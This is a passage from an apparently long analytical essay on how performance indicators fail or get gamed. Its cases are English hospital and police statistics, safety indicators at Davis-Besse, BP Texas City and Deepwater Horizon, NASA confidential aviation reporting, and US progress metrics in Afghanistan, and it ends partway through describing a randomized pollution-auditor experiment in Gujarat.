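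The CQC nevertheless planned to rely more on data as its budget shrank. *Wisdom of patients* reports that its annual budget was due to fall by £32 million, or 13%, by 2019. The CQC replaced Intelligent Monitoring with another tool, CQC Insight, and inspected well-rated trusts less often. Griffiths and colleagues had suggested continuing to inspect every trust in turn, or choosing them at random, because poor care was so common that targeting would save little. In 2024 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash found that the CQC was carrying out fewer than half as many inspections as before the pandemic, and that about a fifth of the services it could rate had never received a rating.

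Waiting-time targets outlived the star ratings, but the NHS stopped meeting most of them. The Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) found that the English NHS was missing nine of the eleven targets in its official handbook, and argued that targets should reflect how much care the service can provide. Labour returned to power that year promising to restore the 18-week standard by 2029. The commentary site Health Policy Insight said this might bring back "targets and terror". In September 2025 the government began publishing league tables of hospital trusts.

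### Crimes the police did not record

Police forces in England and Wales count the crimes they record. Since the early 1980s, interviewers for a national survey have also asked people in their homes about crimes they experienced in the past year, including those they never reported. The interviewers have no stake in a force's performance. The survey leaves out murder, shoplifting and other crimes against businesses, and anyone living in a prison or care home. It is also too small to show whether a particular police station is recording crime properly, so it can check the national trend in the police figures but cannot replace them.

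Labour gave the police targets for reducing crime and for the number of offences "brought to justice", a category that included cautions and on-the-spot fines. Officers could raise the second number more easily by pursuing minor cases, such as cannabis possession, than by investigating a difficult burglary. A falling crime count also made a force look good, which gave its officers a reason not to record some of the crimes that victims reported.

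In 2002 the police adopted a common standard that required them to record a reported incident if it probably amounted to a crime and there was no credible evidence to the contrary. Outside auditors checked every force's compliance for several years, until 2007. Over the next five years recorded crime fell by about 33%, while comparable crime in the victim survey fell by 17%. In 2013 the Office for National Statistics pointed to this widening gap as a sign that the police might be following the standard less closely.

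Later that year James Patrick, a London police constable, told a parliamentary committee that officers were downgrading or failing to record serious offences, including rape. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the National Statistics designation, its mark of quality, from police-recorded crime. The police inspectorate then audited all 43 forces. Its staff examined calls and other reports from the public, decided which ones should have been recorded as crimes, and checked whether they had been. They estimated that the police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, more than 800,000 a year. The figure was about 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence.

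The inspectors attributed many of the failures to poor training, weak supervision and ignorance of the rules, though they also found that pressure to meet targets had affected recording in some forces. The government had scrapped its national police targets in 2010, but some forces had kept their own. An honest officer who misunderstood the standard would have left the same gap in the records as one trying to improve the figures.

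The inspectorate began a programme of repeated audits in 2016, graded each force publicly and returned to those that had done badly. Its estimate of recording accuracy rose from 80.5% in 2014 to about 90% in 2020 and 92% soon afterwards, which means the share of reported crimes missing from the records fell by more than half. Better recording also made crime appear to rise. Recorded violence increased sharply after 2014, while the victim survey showed no comparable increase. Without the survey, a police chief who had corrected the records would have struggled to show that violence itself had not risen as sharply.

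The audits probably caused much of this improvement. Recorded crime diverged from the survey's estimates after the first round of checks ended, and accuracy rose after the second round began. The inspectors also chose their own samples and compared them with the original reports, so a force could not improve its result just by changing its crime totals. But forces also faced hostile publicity and the loss of the quality mark, and they retrained staff and strengthened the role of the registrars who rule on disputed records. Some of the worst forces would probably have scored better on a second visit by chance alone. The inspectorate visited forces at different times, so comparing those it had already audited with those still waiting would test the audits' effect better than the national trend does.

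## Safety indicators at a reactor, a refinery and an oil rig, 2002–2012

English hospitals treat so many patients that an unusual number of deaths can show up within a year or two, but major accidents at reactors and refineries are so rare that a plant's own accident record reveals little about its safety. Suppose a well-run refinery has a major explosion once in 50 years on average, and a badly run one once in 10. The well-run refinery has an 82% chance of going a decade without an explosion, but the badly run one still has a 37% chance. Regulators and companies can't wait that long for evidence, so they count more frequent events, such as minor injuries and small leaks.

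Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed a theory behind this practice in 1931. He estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent big ones. This is plausible when both have the same causes. Clearing loose cables off a floor, for example, prevents fatal falls as well as bruises, but it does not keep flammable vapour inside a pipe. Engineers therefore distinguish personal safety (falls, cuts and vehicle accidents) from process safety (fires, explosions and toxic releases), and a plant can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

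### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power plant in Ohio. Its reactor uses pressurised water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. In early March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked tube in the reactor's steel lid when the tube tipped sideways. Acid leaking through the crack had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than a third of an inch thick, still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, later estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed. If the backup systems had also failed, the fuel would probably have melted.

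In April 2000 the NRC had introduced a system for rating plants that combined its inspectors' findings with performance indicators the plants reported themselves. Green meant acceptable performance, while white, yellow and red marked increasingly serious problems. A white indicator triggered an extra inspection. Davis-Besse received only green ratings until workers found the hole, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress.

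One indicator measured leaks of reactor water. The NRC allowed Davis-Besse to lose up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, and the indicator changed from green to white at half that rate. Until mid-1998 the plant had lost 0.06 gallons a minute or less. The rate then rose as high as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty relief valve. The indicator did not exist yet, but that rate would have turned it white. After repairs in 1999 the rate settled between 0.15 and 0.25, roughly three or four times the old level but still well within the green range.

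A stricter limit might not have helped much. The NRC's 2002 *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* cites tests in which boric acid corroded steel at about four inches a year. Leaks too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly could cause corrosion this fast, so even an accurate leak rate could fail to reveal the danger.

Other signs were easier to see. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers cleaned acid off the building's air coolers 28 times, though the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. The radiation monitors' filters had needed changing once a month, but now acid sometimes clogged them within a day. In 1999 a laboratory found rust in the filters, which meant that steel was corroding somewhere. A plant official said that during refuelling in 2000 he had shown one of the NRC's resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured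 acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember the photographs, but told GAO that he would not have considered them significant at the time.

The plant's own auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the lid that year. The engineers had in fact left some of the acid behind because the plant was due to restart. The auditors had read the paperwork without looking at the lid or the videotapes of it, so their audit was not an independent check on the records it was supposed to test.

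Good ratings also reduced scrutiny. NRC officials considered Davis-Besse a good performer, so they inspected it less and spent little time discussing it. Under the new system, inspectors' reports covered only issues of more than minor significance, so the leak, which was below the limit, disappeared from them. In August 2001 the NRC asked plants like Davis-Besse to check for cracked tubes by the end of the year, but it later let Davis-Besse wait until February 2002. In September 2001 it cancelled its procedure for inspecting plants' acid-corrosion programmes because inspectors had rarely used it.

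The task force concluded that the damage had been preventable. By the spring of 2000 the resident inspectors knew most, if not all, of the facts they needed. The plant had a persistent leak that nobody could trace, steel was corroding somewhere, and workers had found large acid deposits on the lid at three refuellings in a row, but nobody had put these facts together. The task force recommended better leak indicators, possibly including one for leaks that a plant had found but not fixed. It made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page.

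GAO wanted the NRC to go further and develop a way to detect early signs that a plant's approach to safety was deteriorating. The NRC refused, arguing that this would draw it into managing the plants. It also complained in a letter that GAO's draft report was not balanced (NRC 2004). GAO replied that it was asking the NRC to look for changes in the data, not to tell plants how to run themselves. GAO's argument is stronger, because a regulator can compare a plant's leak rate with its past rates, or ask why the plant changes its filters so often, without managing the plant.

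### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without draining any. The tower's level gauge covered only the bottom few feet. Shortly after 1 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control screen showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

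BP's executives were also relying on a measure that did not cover the danger. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, found that they had judged safety mainly by the injury rate:

injury rate = recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The injury rate is the number of injuries, excluding deaths, per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for a hundred full-time employees. In 2003 and 2004 it was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme, where safety counted for 10% of the bonus and cost for 50%. In July 2004 local managers told a visiting BP executive that the rate was the "best ever". Three workers died in accidents at the refinery that year, but BP still raised the site's bonuses.

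Process safety worsened over the same period. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of process safety tasks that the refinery completed on schedule fell from 95% to 79%. The refinery's process safety manager noted that the share had been falling since BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict such a decline when a company stops paying for one part of a job and keeps paying for others.

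BP had many warnings besides these numbers. Consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, and in January 2005 reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. Eight days before the disaster, the site's safety plan warned that the refinery would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months. A BP vice president responsible for refinery safety told investigators that executives had considered stepping in but had not, because injury rates had improved.

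BP already knew that injury rates were a weak indicator. In 2004 three of its engineers, including Texas City's process safety manager, published the lessons of three incidents at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland and warned that counting days away from work did not give a good indication of process safety. A better indicator would not have been enough at Texas City, though, because BP had also cut spending on old equipment for years. It ordered another 25% cut for 2005, and the refinery's manager got less than half of it reversed.

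At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that BP had missed its chance to learn from Grangemouth and that its process safety staff were too weak to influence major decisions, and it doubted that BP was the only company with these problems. The federal workplace safety regulator also paid too little attention to process safety, because it concentrated on sites with high injury rates. It made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

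### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later BP was drilling a well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. On 20 April 2010, senior managers from both companies visited the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. That night gas from the well exploded and killed 11 people.

The crew had run a negative pressure test on the well a few hours earlier. They were about to replace the heavy drilling mud, which held back the oil and gas, with lighter seawater, so they needed to know whether the cement at the bottom would hold without the mud. In this test, a crew lowers the pressure inside the well, closes it and watches. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows.

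The pressure on the main pipe kept coming back and eventually reached 1,400 pounds per square inch. One crew member attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which mud higher up supposedly pressed on a rubber seal and raised the reading. The crew and BP's supervisors then watched a second, narrower pipe for half an hour, saw no flow, and declared the test a success. But both pipes led into the same well, so both should have read zero if the cement had been sound. Industry experts consulted by the presidential commission's investigators rejected the bladder theory.

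Unlike the injury rate, this test measured the right thing and detected the danger. The people reading it got two conflicting results and accepted the reassuring one. Neither federal regulators nor the industry had set a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test. A written rule that any pressure on either pipe meant failure would have made the result much harder to explain away.

The celebration shows what the two companies chose to reward, but it does not show that a good injury record made the crew careless. Transocean was slow to change what it rewarded. In 2011 it told shareholders that, by its usual statistics, 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our company's history", and it paid bonuses partly on that basis. After a public outcry, its senior executives donated the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

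### Four tiers of warning

After Texas City, the CSB asked the industry and its unions to agree on indicators for process safety. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, published them in April 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. They cover losses of containment, meaning unplanned releases of material from pipes and vessels, and the weaknesses that might cause them.

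| Tier | What it counts | Examples from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases that are large or do serious harm | A fire in March 2004 that caused $30 million in damage |
| 2 | Smaller releases that do less harm | Some of the 607 losses of containment in 2004 |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a process going outside its safe limits | Liquid above the gauge's range in over three-quarters of the tower's start-ups in five years |
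| 4 | How well the plant maintains its barriers, through inspections, training and repairs | 79% of process safety tasks completed on schedule, against a target of 90% |

A release belongs in Tier 1 if it kills someone, causes an injury that requires time off work, forces an evacuation or starts a costly fire. A large enough release also belongs there even if it does no harm, so a plant can't leave out a big leak just because the wind blew the gas away. For flammable gas, the threshold is 500 kilograms within an hour for Tier 1 and 50 kilograms for Tier 2.

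Tiers 1 and 2 are lagging indicators, which count failures that have already happened. Their definitions are standard, so companies can publish and compare them. Tiers 3 and 4 are meant to give earlier warning, and each plant adapts them to its own equipment and uses the results internally. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports that the third edition, published in 2021, made it mandatory to weight events by severity. Unweighted counts can be the same for two plants even when one has had much worse accidents.

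### Whether small failures predict large ones

The tiers are based on the hypothesis that neglected barriers allow processes to drift outside their limits, some of these excursions cause small leaks, and a few leaks become disasters. If this is right, the lower tiers should get worse first.

Texas City had warnings at every level, which fits the hypothesis well, but investigators choose plants that have already exploded. Testing whether a fall in completed tasks from 95% to 79% predicts an explosion would also require knowing how many plants had a similar fall without one. Companies mostly keep those figures private, and there is little published evidence either way. The English hospital regulator's risk score also combined indicators that looked sensible, but it did not predict inspectors' ratings.

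Chance makes the hypothesis hard to test even with good data. A refinery that averages two Tier 1 events a year will have none in about 14% of years and four or more in another 14%, even if its safety doesn't change. Researchers would need many years of data to tell whether its lower-tier measures had predicted its Tier 1 events. Pooling refineries would give them more events to study, but Tier 3 and 4 measures differ between refineries, so they would be comparing different things.

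Another weakness is that companies divide the number of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events by hours worked. Two events in two million hours give a rate of 0.2 per 200,000 hours. If the plant brings in contractors and doubles its hours, the same two events give a rate of 0.1. Hours are easy to count and companies already record them, but they are a poor measure of how much dangerous material a plant handles.

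The CSB had wanted both early-warning and lagging indicators to be reported publicly nationwide, but the standard makes only the lagging tiers public. The United Steelworkers, the main refinery workers' union, left the drafting committee in 2009 because it thought the industry had too much control. The case for keeping the lower, early-warning tiers private is that they suit each plant better and that publishing them would encourage gaming. Gaming is a real risk. Before the explosion, staff at Texas City had ticked off start-up steps they had not carried out. But outsiders must then rely on a company's managers to notice and act on the warnings, and BP's managers did not. In 2022 the CSB accepted the standard as an alternative and closed its recommendation.

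For now, the lower tiers are most useful as reasons to investigate. An engineer can see the danger without a statistical model when liquid repeatedly rises above the range of a gauge.

### Confidential reports in aviation

All these indicators depend on people reporting what went wrong. The vent system at the centre of the Texas City disaster had failed eight times before. Staff never entered three of those failures in any BP database, and the company investigated only two as safety incidents. According to the refinery's own safety plan, fear of the consequences kept people from reporting everything.

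American aviation had faced this problem much earlier. In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too soon and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

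The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, the space agency, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million. Experienced pilots and air traffic controllers read them, remove the names and send out alerts about urgent hazards. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

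A report can explain why a mistake seemed reasonable at the time, which a count cannot. A pilot might write that two runway signs look alike in the rain, and the airport can then change one of them. NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a rate, because people choose whether to send them. If reports of pilots flying at the wrong altitude double, pilots may be making more mistakes, or they may have become more willing to admit them. A count of 800 shows that the problem occurred at least 800 times (assuming the reports are accurate and describe separate events), but not how often it occurred. Counts of AI incidents have the same limitation.

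This also makes the number of reports unsuitable as a target. If an airline rewarded its pilots for sending fewer reports, the number could fall to zero within a month without flights becoming any safer.

The system's effect on safety is hard to measure. Fatal accidents on American airlines have become far rarer since 1976, but over the same period airlines also adopted better engines, collision-avoidance equipment and ground-proximity alarms. No similar country adopted these changes without confidential reporting, or the reverse, in a way that would separate their effects. The evidence for smaller improvements is better, because reports have led airports and the FAA to correct particular charts, signs and procedures, though nobody knows how many accidents those corrections prevented.

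## Measuring progress in Afghanistan, 2009–2021

American officers in Afghanistan could learn from Vietnam. In *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, Bithorn (2014) quotes a warning from the Army's counterinsurgency manual that the body count had given commanders only a small part of the information they needed. McCann (2017) argues in *'Killing Is our Business and Business Is Good'* that the military nevertheless kept its faith in management by numbers.

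The war had begun in 2001, when the United States attacked the terrorist group al-Qaeda and overthrew the Taliban government that sheltered it. By 2009 the Taliban were waging a strong insurgency. A NATO-led coalition sent more troops to hold them back while it trained an Afghan army and police force to take over. Four measures shaped what officials and the public believed about its progress:

| Measure | Who supplied it | What depended on it |
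|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacks | Coalition and Afghan units | Public claims that the Taliban were weakening |
| Readiness of Afghan units | Coalition officers, who were partly judging their own work | The schedule for handing over security |
| Size of the Afghan forces | Afghan commanders and ministries | Salaries that the United States paid |
| Control of districts | The coalition's regional commanders | A goal of government control over 80% of the population |

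Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008. Officials in Vietnam had never faced a watchdog like it. SIGAR belonged to no department, could examine every agency's reconstruction spending, and reported to Congress each quarter. No agency head could cancel its audits. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) puts reconstruction spending at about $145 billion by 2021, including nearly $90 billion for the Afghan forces.

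### The withdrawn claim about attacks

In December 2012 Leon Panetta, the secretary of defense, said that violence was down and the Taliban were losing. The next month the coalition reported on its website that the Taliban had made 7% fewer attacks in 2012 than in 2011. It later removed the report without explanation. After the Associated Press asked about it, the coalition admitted that attacks had not fallen, according to CBS News (2013). Its database had left out some attacks reported from operations that Afghan forces carried out alone. Talking Points Memo's *Taliban Attacks Not Down After All* estimates from the coalition's charts that the coalition counted more than 28,000 attacks, so an error of 7% would be about 2,000 attacks.

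A spokesman called this a record-keeping error, and there is no evidence that anyone falsified the figures. But the error made the handover look more successful than it was. Suppose the Taliban make 1,000 attacks a month in two consecutive years. The coalition records them all in the first year. In the second, Afghan units work alone where 100 of the attacks take place, and 70 of those are never entered in the database. The recorded count falls by 7% although the number of attacks is the same, and the count will fall further as the coalition hands over more of the country. The sensors in Laos similarly missed trucks that moved to unwatched roads.

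The coalition's definition left out roadside bombs that troops found before they exploded, so better bomb detection could lower the count even if the Taliban were planting just as many.

In March 2013 the coalition stopped publishing attack figures and said it would not release corrected figures for 2012. A spokesman told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that the data would become less accurate as Afghans did more of the fighting. He added that about 80% of attacks took place where less than 20% of the population lived. Both points are reasonable, but they were just as relevant when officials cited a reported decline in attacks as good news. The coalition could have kept publishing the count with an estimate of how much of the fighting it covered.

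### Grades for Afghan units

From 2005 the military used four successive systems to rate Afghan units. Until 2010 its ratings dealt only with what units had received and produced, such as equipment and trained men, which hid the effects of corruption and bad leadership. They also gave the Afghans a reason not to improve, because a better rating meant less coalition support. A new system introduced in 2010 changed its own grades four times in 16 months, as SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) shows:

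| | April 2010 | October 2010 | August 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Effective with advisors | Independent | Independent with advisors |
| Second | Effective with assistance | Effective with advisors | Effective with advisors |
| Third | Dependent on coalition forces for success | Effective with assistance | Effective with assistance |
| Fourth | Barely effective | Developing | Developing with partners |
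| Lowest | Ineffective | Established | Established |

By October 2010 a commander could no longer report that an Afghan unit was ineffective. The worst grade was "established", which would be true of any unit that existed. The coalition wanted forces that could fight alone, but from August 2011 even the best grade described a unit with foreign advisers. Each version of the rating system also set different thresholds, so nobody could tell whether a unit whose grade had risen since the previous year had improved. SIGAR concluded that the military had used these systems to create an "illusion of progress".

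American agencies used similarly weak measures outside the army. SIGAR's *The Risk of Doing the Wrong Thing Perfectly* (2021) found that the Pentagon focused more on what its contractors delivered than on the effect, and often treated evaluation as a matter of compliance. SIGAR's *What We Need to Learn* (2021) lists oversimplified measures, such as whether people had been paid and whether contractors had put up buildings. A police station could meet both standards even if the Afghan government could not afford to run it.

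### Soldiers who existed only on the payroll

Afghan commanders could profit from "ghost soldiers", men who appeared on the payroll but had deserted, died or never existed. South Vietnamese officers had run the same fraud. Many real soldiers had no bank account, and the agents who delivered their pay in cash sometimes kept up to half. SIGAR estimated that about $300 million a year went to police whose existence nobody could verify.

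The American-led training command tried four automated systems to keep false entries off the payroll. In 2016 the Pentagon began planning the last of them, the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, which had cost $64.8 million by June 2021. A separate Afghan database held fingerprints and other biometric records. Linking the two would have matched each salary to one person's biometric records, so that a commander could not invent a recruit or enrol the same man twice.

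The automatic link between the biometric and pay databases never worked. Staff compared them by hand each month until the pandemic disrupted the checks, and SIGAR still found 7,100 duplicate national identity numbers in the pay system. Even a working link would have shown only that a man had once given his fingerprints. The payroll office needed attendance records from his unit to know whether he was still serving.

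In April and May 2019 the new system listed fewer than 80,000 soldiers as eligible for basic pay, while the defence ministry's records listed about 181,000. The Pentagon attributed the gap to staffing changes, because the system left out anyone without an assigned post at the end of a pay period. The lower figure was therefore not a reliable headcount either.

The police figures from the last weeks of the war are harder to excuse:

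| Date in 2021 | Police on the books | Recorded as present | Implied number present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 111,850 | 96.5% | 107,900 |
| 29 July | 112,431 | 94.2% | 105,900 |
| 14 August | 112,924 | 93.5% | 105,600 |

By late July the Taliban had taken roughly half the country's districts, and on 15 August the government collapsed. According to the records, the police had grown by about 1,000 over those seven weeks and lost only 2% of the officers present for duty.

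The Biden administration repeatedly put the Afghan forces at around 300,000. Khalid Payenda, a former Afghan finance minister, later estimated that only 40,000 to 50,000 troops had been available. This is one man's estimate, made after the defeat, and the difference would include deserters as well as "ghost" soldiers who existed only on paper. But Pentagon officials agreed that the army's figures were unreliable. In 2022 SIGAR identified about $232 million in salary payments that lacked proper records, went to suspicious units or never reached the accounts of defence ministry personnel.

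The system did have some use. Pentagon officials said that after Ramadan ended in May 2021, it gave them the first sign that more soldiers were deserting.

### District control

From late 2015, the coalition's regional commanders rated each district (there were 407 by 2019) as under government control or influence, under insurgent control or influence, or contested. The ratings were openly subjective, but they did record bad news. KUOW, an American public radio station, reported that the share of districts under government control or influence fell from 72% in November 2015 to 54% in October 2018.

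In November 2017 General John Nicholson, who led the coalition, called the ratings a key measure. He and the Afghan president had set a goal of government control over 80% of the population by the end of 2019. The figure in the last assessment, dated 22 October 2018, was about 63%, according to SIGAR's *Operation Oversight* (2019), the inspector general's podcast. (As with Vietnam's hamlets, the government's share of the population was higher than its share of places.)

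In March 2019 the coalition told SIGAR that it had stopped making the assessments. It said they were "of limited decision-making value" to Nicholson's successor, General Scott Miller, who was trying to bring about a negotiated settlement. Newer measures had usually replaced earlier ones, but nothing replaced this one. John Sopko, the inspector general, told Military Times that everybody in Afghanistan, including the Taliban, knew who controlled each district, and that only American taxpayers did not.

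Miller may not have needed a quarterly table of territory if he was no longer trying to gain any. But the territory each side held affected what it could demand in negotiations, and the Afghan army would have to hold those districts after the Americans left. Congress was also still paying for that army and needed to know how it was doing.

### Two critiques of the numbers

Analysts were questioning how the coalition combined its measures long before the district ratings ended. In 2011, the *Naval War College Review* published two critiques by men who had worked on the subject. Downes-Martin (2011) based *Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken* on six weeks as an adviser to a Marine commander in 2010. Headquarters was demanding more numbers than units could collect. A planner at a civilian agency told him that he invented any data he lacked. When a colonel asked troops whether they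 did the same, the reply was "Is this a trick question, sir?"

Staff then averaged their one-to-five grades of conditions, as if the steps between grades were equal. Downes-Martin compared this to adding military ranks. A captain is an O-3 and a major is an O-4, but together they do not make a brigadier general, who is an O-7. The coalition also placed each district's whole population at one point on a five-step scale, from support for the insurgents to support for the government. One staff proposed rating a district as neutral if half its people actively supported each side. A district where nobody had chosen a side would get the same rating, although it would need a very different policy.

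Officers also misread polls. District surveys had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the margin on the difference between two independent polls was about 14 points (the square root of 10² + 10²). Downes-Martin's advice to ignore changes smaller than about 20 points was a little strict, but officers were claiming trends from much smaller changes. One dashboard let them report that a trend was improving, static or declining, but had no option for "unknown". The officer in charge explained that the military does not like to admit that it does not know.

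These faults could be corrected, but Downes-Martin also objected that nobody had a tested theory connecting the numbers to the outcome that mattered, which was whether a district would stay stable after the coalition left. The war was not over, so there were no outcomes to test a theory against. He concluded that assessments had to depend on professional judgment, informed by numbers. But the lack of outcomes also weakens his alternative, because officers cannot improve their forecasts if they never learn whether those forecasts were right. In the studies where formulas matched or outperformed experts, researchers knew how each case had turned out.

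His practical advice is sounder. He proposed that each regional command set aside staff to assess its own progress, separate from those who answered headquarters' requests. They would ask how likely the region was to remain stable if the coalition left on a given date, and write out in plain English why each objective mattered. They would choose what to count only after doing this. Someone would also have the job of arguing that things were going badly.

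In *Why Operations Assessments Fail*, Schroden (2011) attributed failed assessments more to the military as an institution than to its calculations. The military had no senior advocate for assessment, no training course for it and no career specialists. He recommended that it stop making assessments until it had fixed these problems.

### Written judgments or a new village rating

Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) summarises a book-length study by Ben Connable of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. Connable compared Vietnam with Afghanistan and found that assessments of both wars relied on national totals that were often inaccurate and misleading. He proposed "contextual assessment", in which local commanders send written judgments up with the data so that readers in the capital can see what a number meant locally.

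A review of Connable's *Embracing the Fog of War* in Strategic Studies Quarterly illustrates why written reports from commanders might help. In its example, roadside bombings increase equally in two villages, but the insurgents are making a last effort before leaving one and are moving into the other. Accurate counts would show the same increase in both villages, while a paragraph from each commander could explain the difference. The review also notes that much of Connable's argument would apply to any war.

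Bithorn, an Army major who had commanded a company in Afghanistan, wanted a better rating system instead. He thought the coalition counted attacks because the trend looked good, although the Taliban could lose nearly every battle and still win by gaining influence, staging high-profile attacks and intimidating the Afghan security forces. His proposed system, modelled on Vietnam's hamlet ratings, would track security, public services and attitudes to the government in each village. Officers would set it up at the start of a campaign and maintain it for years.

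Unlike written judgments, a fixed set of questions lets a new commander compare this year's answers with last year's. This mattered in Afghanistan, where most Americans left within a year and their replacements knew little about what had already been tried, as SIGAR (2020) told Congress. But the Vietnamese ratings had measured security much better than local government, and local government would matter most in Bithorn's version. They had also depended on an American adviser in each district. When Bithorn was writing in 2014, foreign troops were leaving, and Afghan officials would have had to rate their own government.

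Written judgments can be just as self-serving as grades. SIGAR warned that some of the military's systems were open to confirmation bias because officers had to assess their own performance or write subjective narratives. Schroden wanted assessments to be more like research papers, with evidence for each claim, but the commander under review would still have controlled much of the evidence. The two proposals could be combined, with advisers answering the same questions every month and explaining any change in writing, while a team from outside the chain of command revisited a random sample of villages.

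The coalition adopted parts of Connable's approach. By 2011 its assessment group had begun writing its quarterly reviews as narratives, and it later overhauled the whole process. It kept the narratives secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were more accurate. The public still received simple totals, including the false claim about attacks in 2012. Like Bithorn's proposal, the later district ratings tracked local control over time, but they did not include his detailed questions about village life, and the published versions lacked the explanations Connable had called for.

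### What officials knew and what they did

SIGAR, the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, issued nearly 900 reports before it closed on 31 January 2026. It made nearly 1,500 recommendations, identified 1,911 weaknesses in agencies' controls and found at least $26 billion in waste. Its investigations led to 171 criminal convictions. These figures show that SIGAR worked hard and caught criminals, but they measure its own output and can't show whether the Afghan forces improved.

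The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) had no power to make agencies follow its advice. While it was studying the collapse of the Afghan forces, the Pentagon and the State Department denied it access to their staff and mostly declined to answer its requests for information. SIGAR also depended on the coalition for the district ratings, so it could not continue them on its own. It could still use data from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data Project, an outside group that tracks political violence, which recorded 39% more security incidents in the winter of 2018–19 than in the previous winter. The coalition could not stop this count, but the count measured violence and did not show who governed a district.

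Intelligence agencies offered another view from outside the military command. Their analysts had less reason than field commanders to report success, but they also saw less of the country. James Mattis, a retired general and former secretary of defense, complained to SIGAR that many of them had never been to Afghanistan or had lived only in the protected zone in Kabul. Most of the agencies' assessments remain secret, so it is hard to say how often they were right.

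Some failures came from missing information. In remote and dangerous areas, nobody could reliably count attacks or soldiers, let alone measure morale. Each year the training command had to inspect all the sensitive equipment it had given the Afghans, but in the year to April 2020 it inspected only 40%, partly because travel was too dangerous. Better instruments, or more people willing to take risks, might have filled some of these gaps.

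In other cases officials had enough information to act. They knew that the payroll was unreliable, but kept asking Congress for billions of dollars to fund the Afghan forces until the government fell. The Intercept (2023) quotes a critic who found it damning that people had been telling the military about the forces' problems for years. Officials also knew about corruption near the top. In 2010 an American-trained task force arrested an ally of President Hamid Karzai, and Karzai had him released within hours. That September President Obama told American agencies to stop investigating senior Afghan officials, according to SIGAR. A better measure of corruption would not have changed that decision, because Washington depended on the people it would have exposed.

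An accurate headcount might not have prevented the Afghan government's collapse. SIGAR names the American decision to withdraw as the first cause, because it destroyed the Afghan forces' morale and took away the airstrikes and maintenance crews they relied on. Even a real army of 300,000 might have broken under those conditions. But the U.S. military had designed forces that could not manage without this support, and ten years earlier the best grade it gave a unit was "independent with advisors".

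## Experiments with independent auditors, automatic instruments and second tests, 1990–2022

The best evidence on how much a check can achieve comes from studies of factories, air monitors and school tests, where researchers have compared the same kind of number with and without a check. In one case, they decided at random who would face it. By contrast, researchers can't test whether the war in Afghanistan would have ended differently with an honest payroll, and the audits of English police records, which probably improved the records, had no comparison group.

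### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that are likely to pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm can't work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator can bar auditors who file false reports. But plants could buy an audit for as little as $200, far less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

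Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly chose about half for a new system that ran for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
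2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Other plants paid 24,000 on average.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
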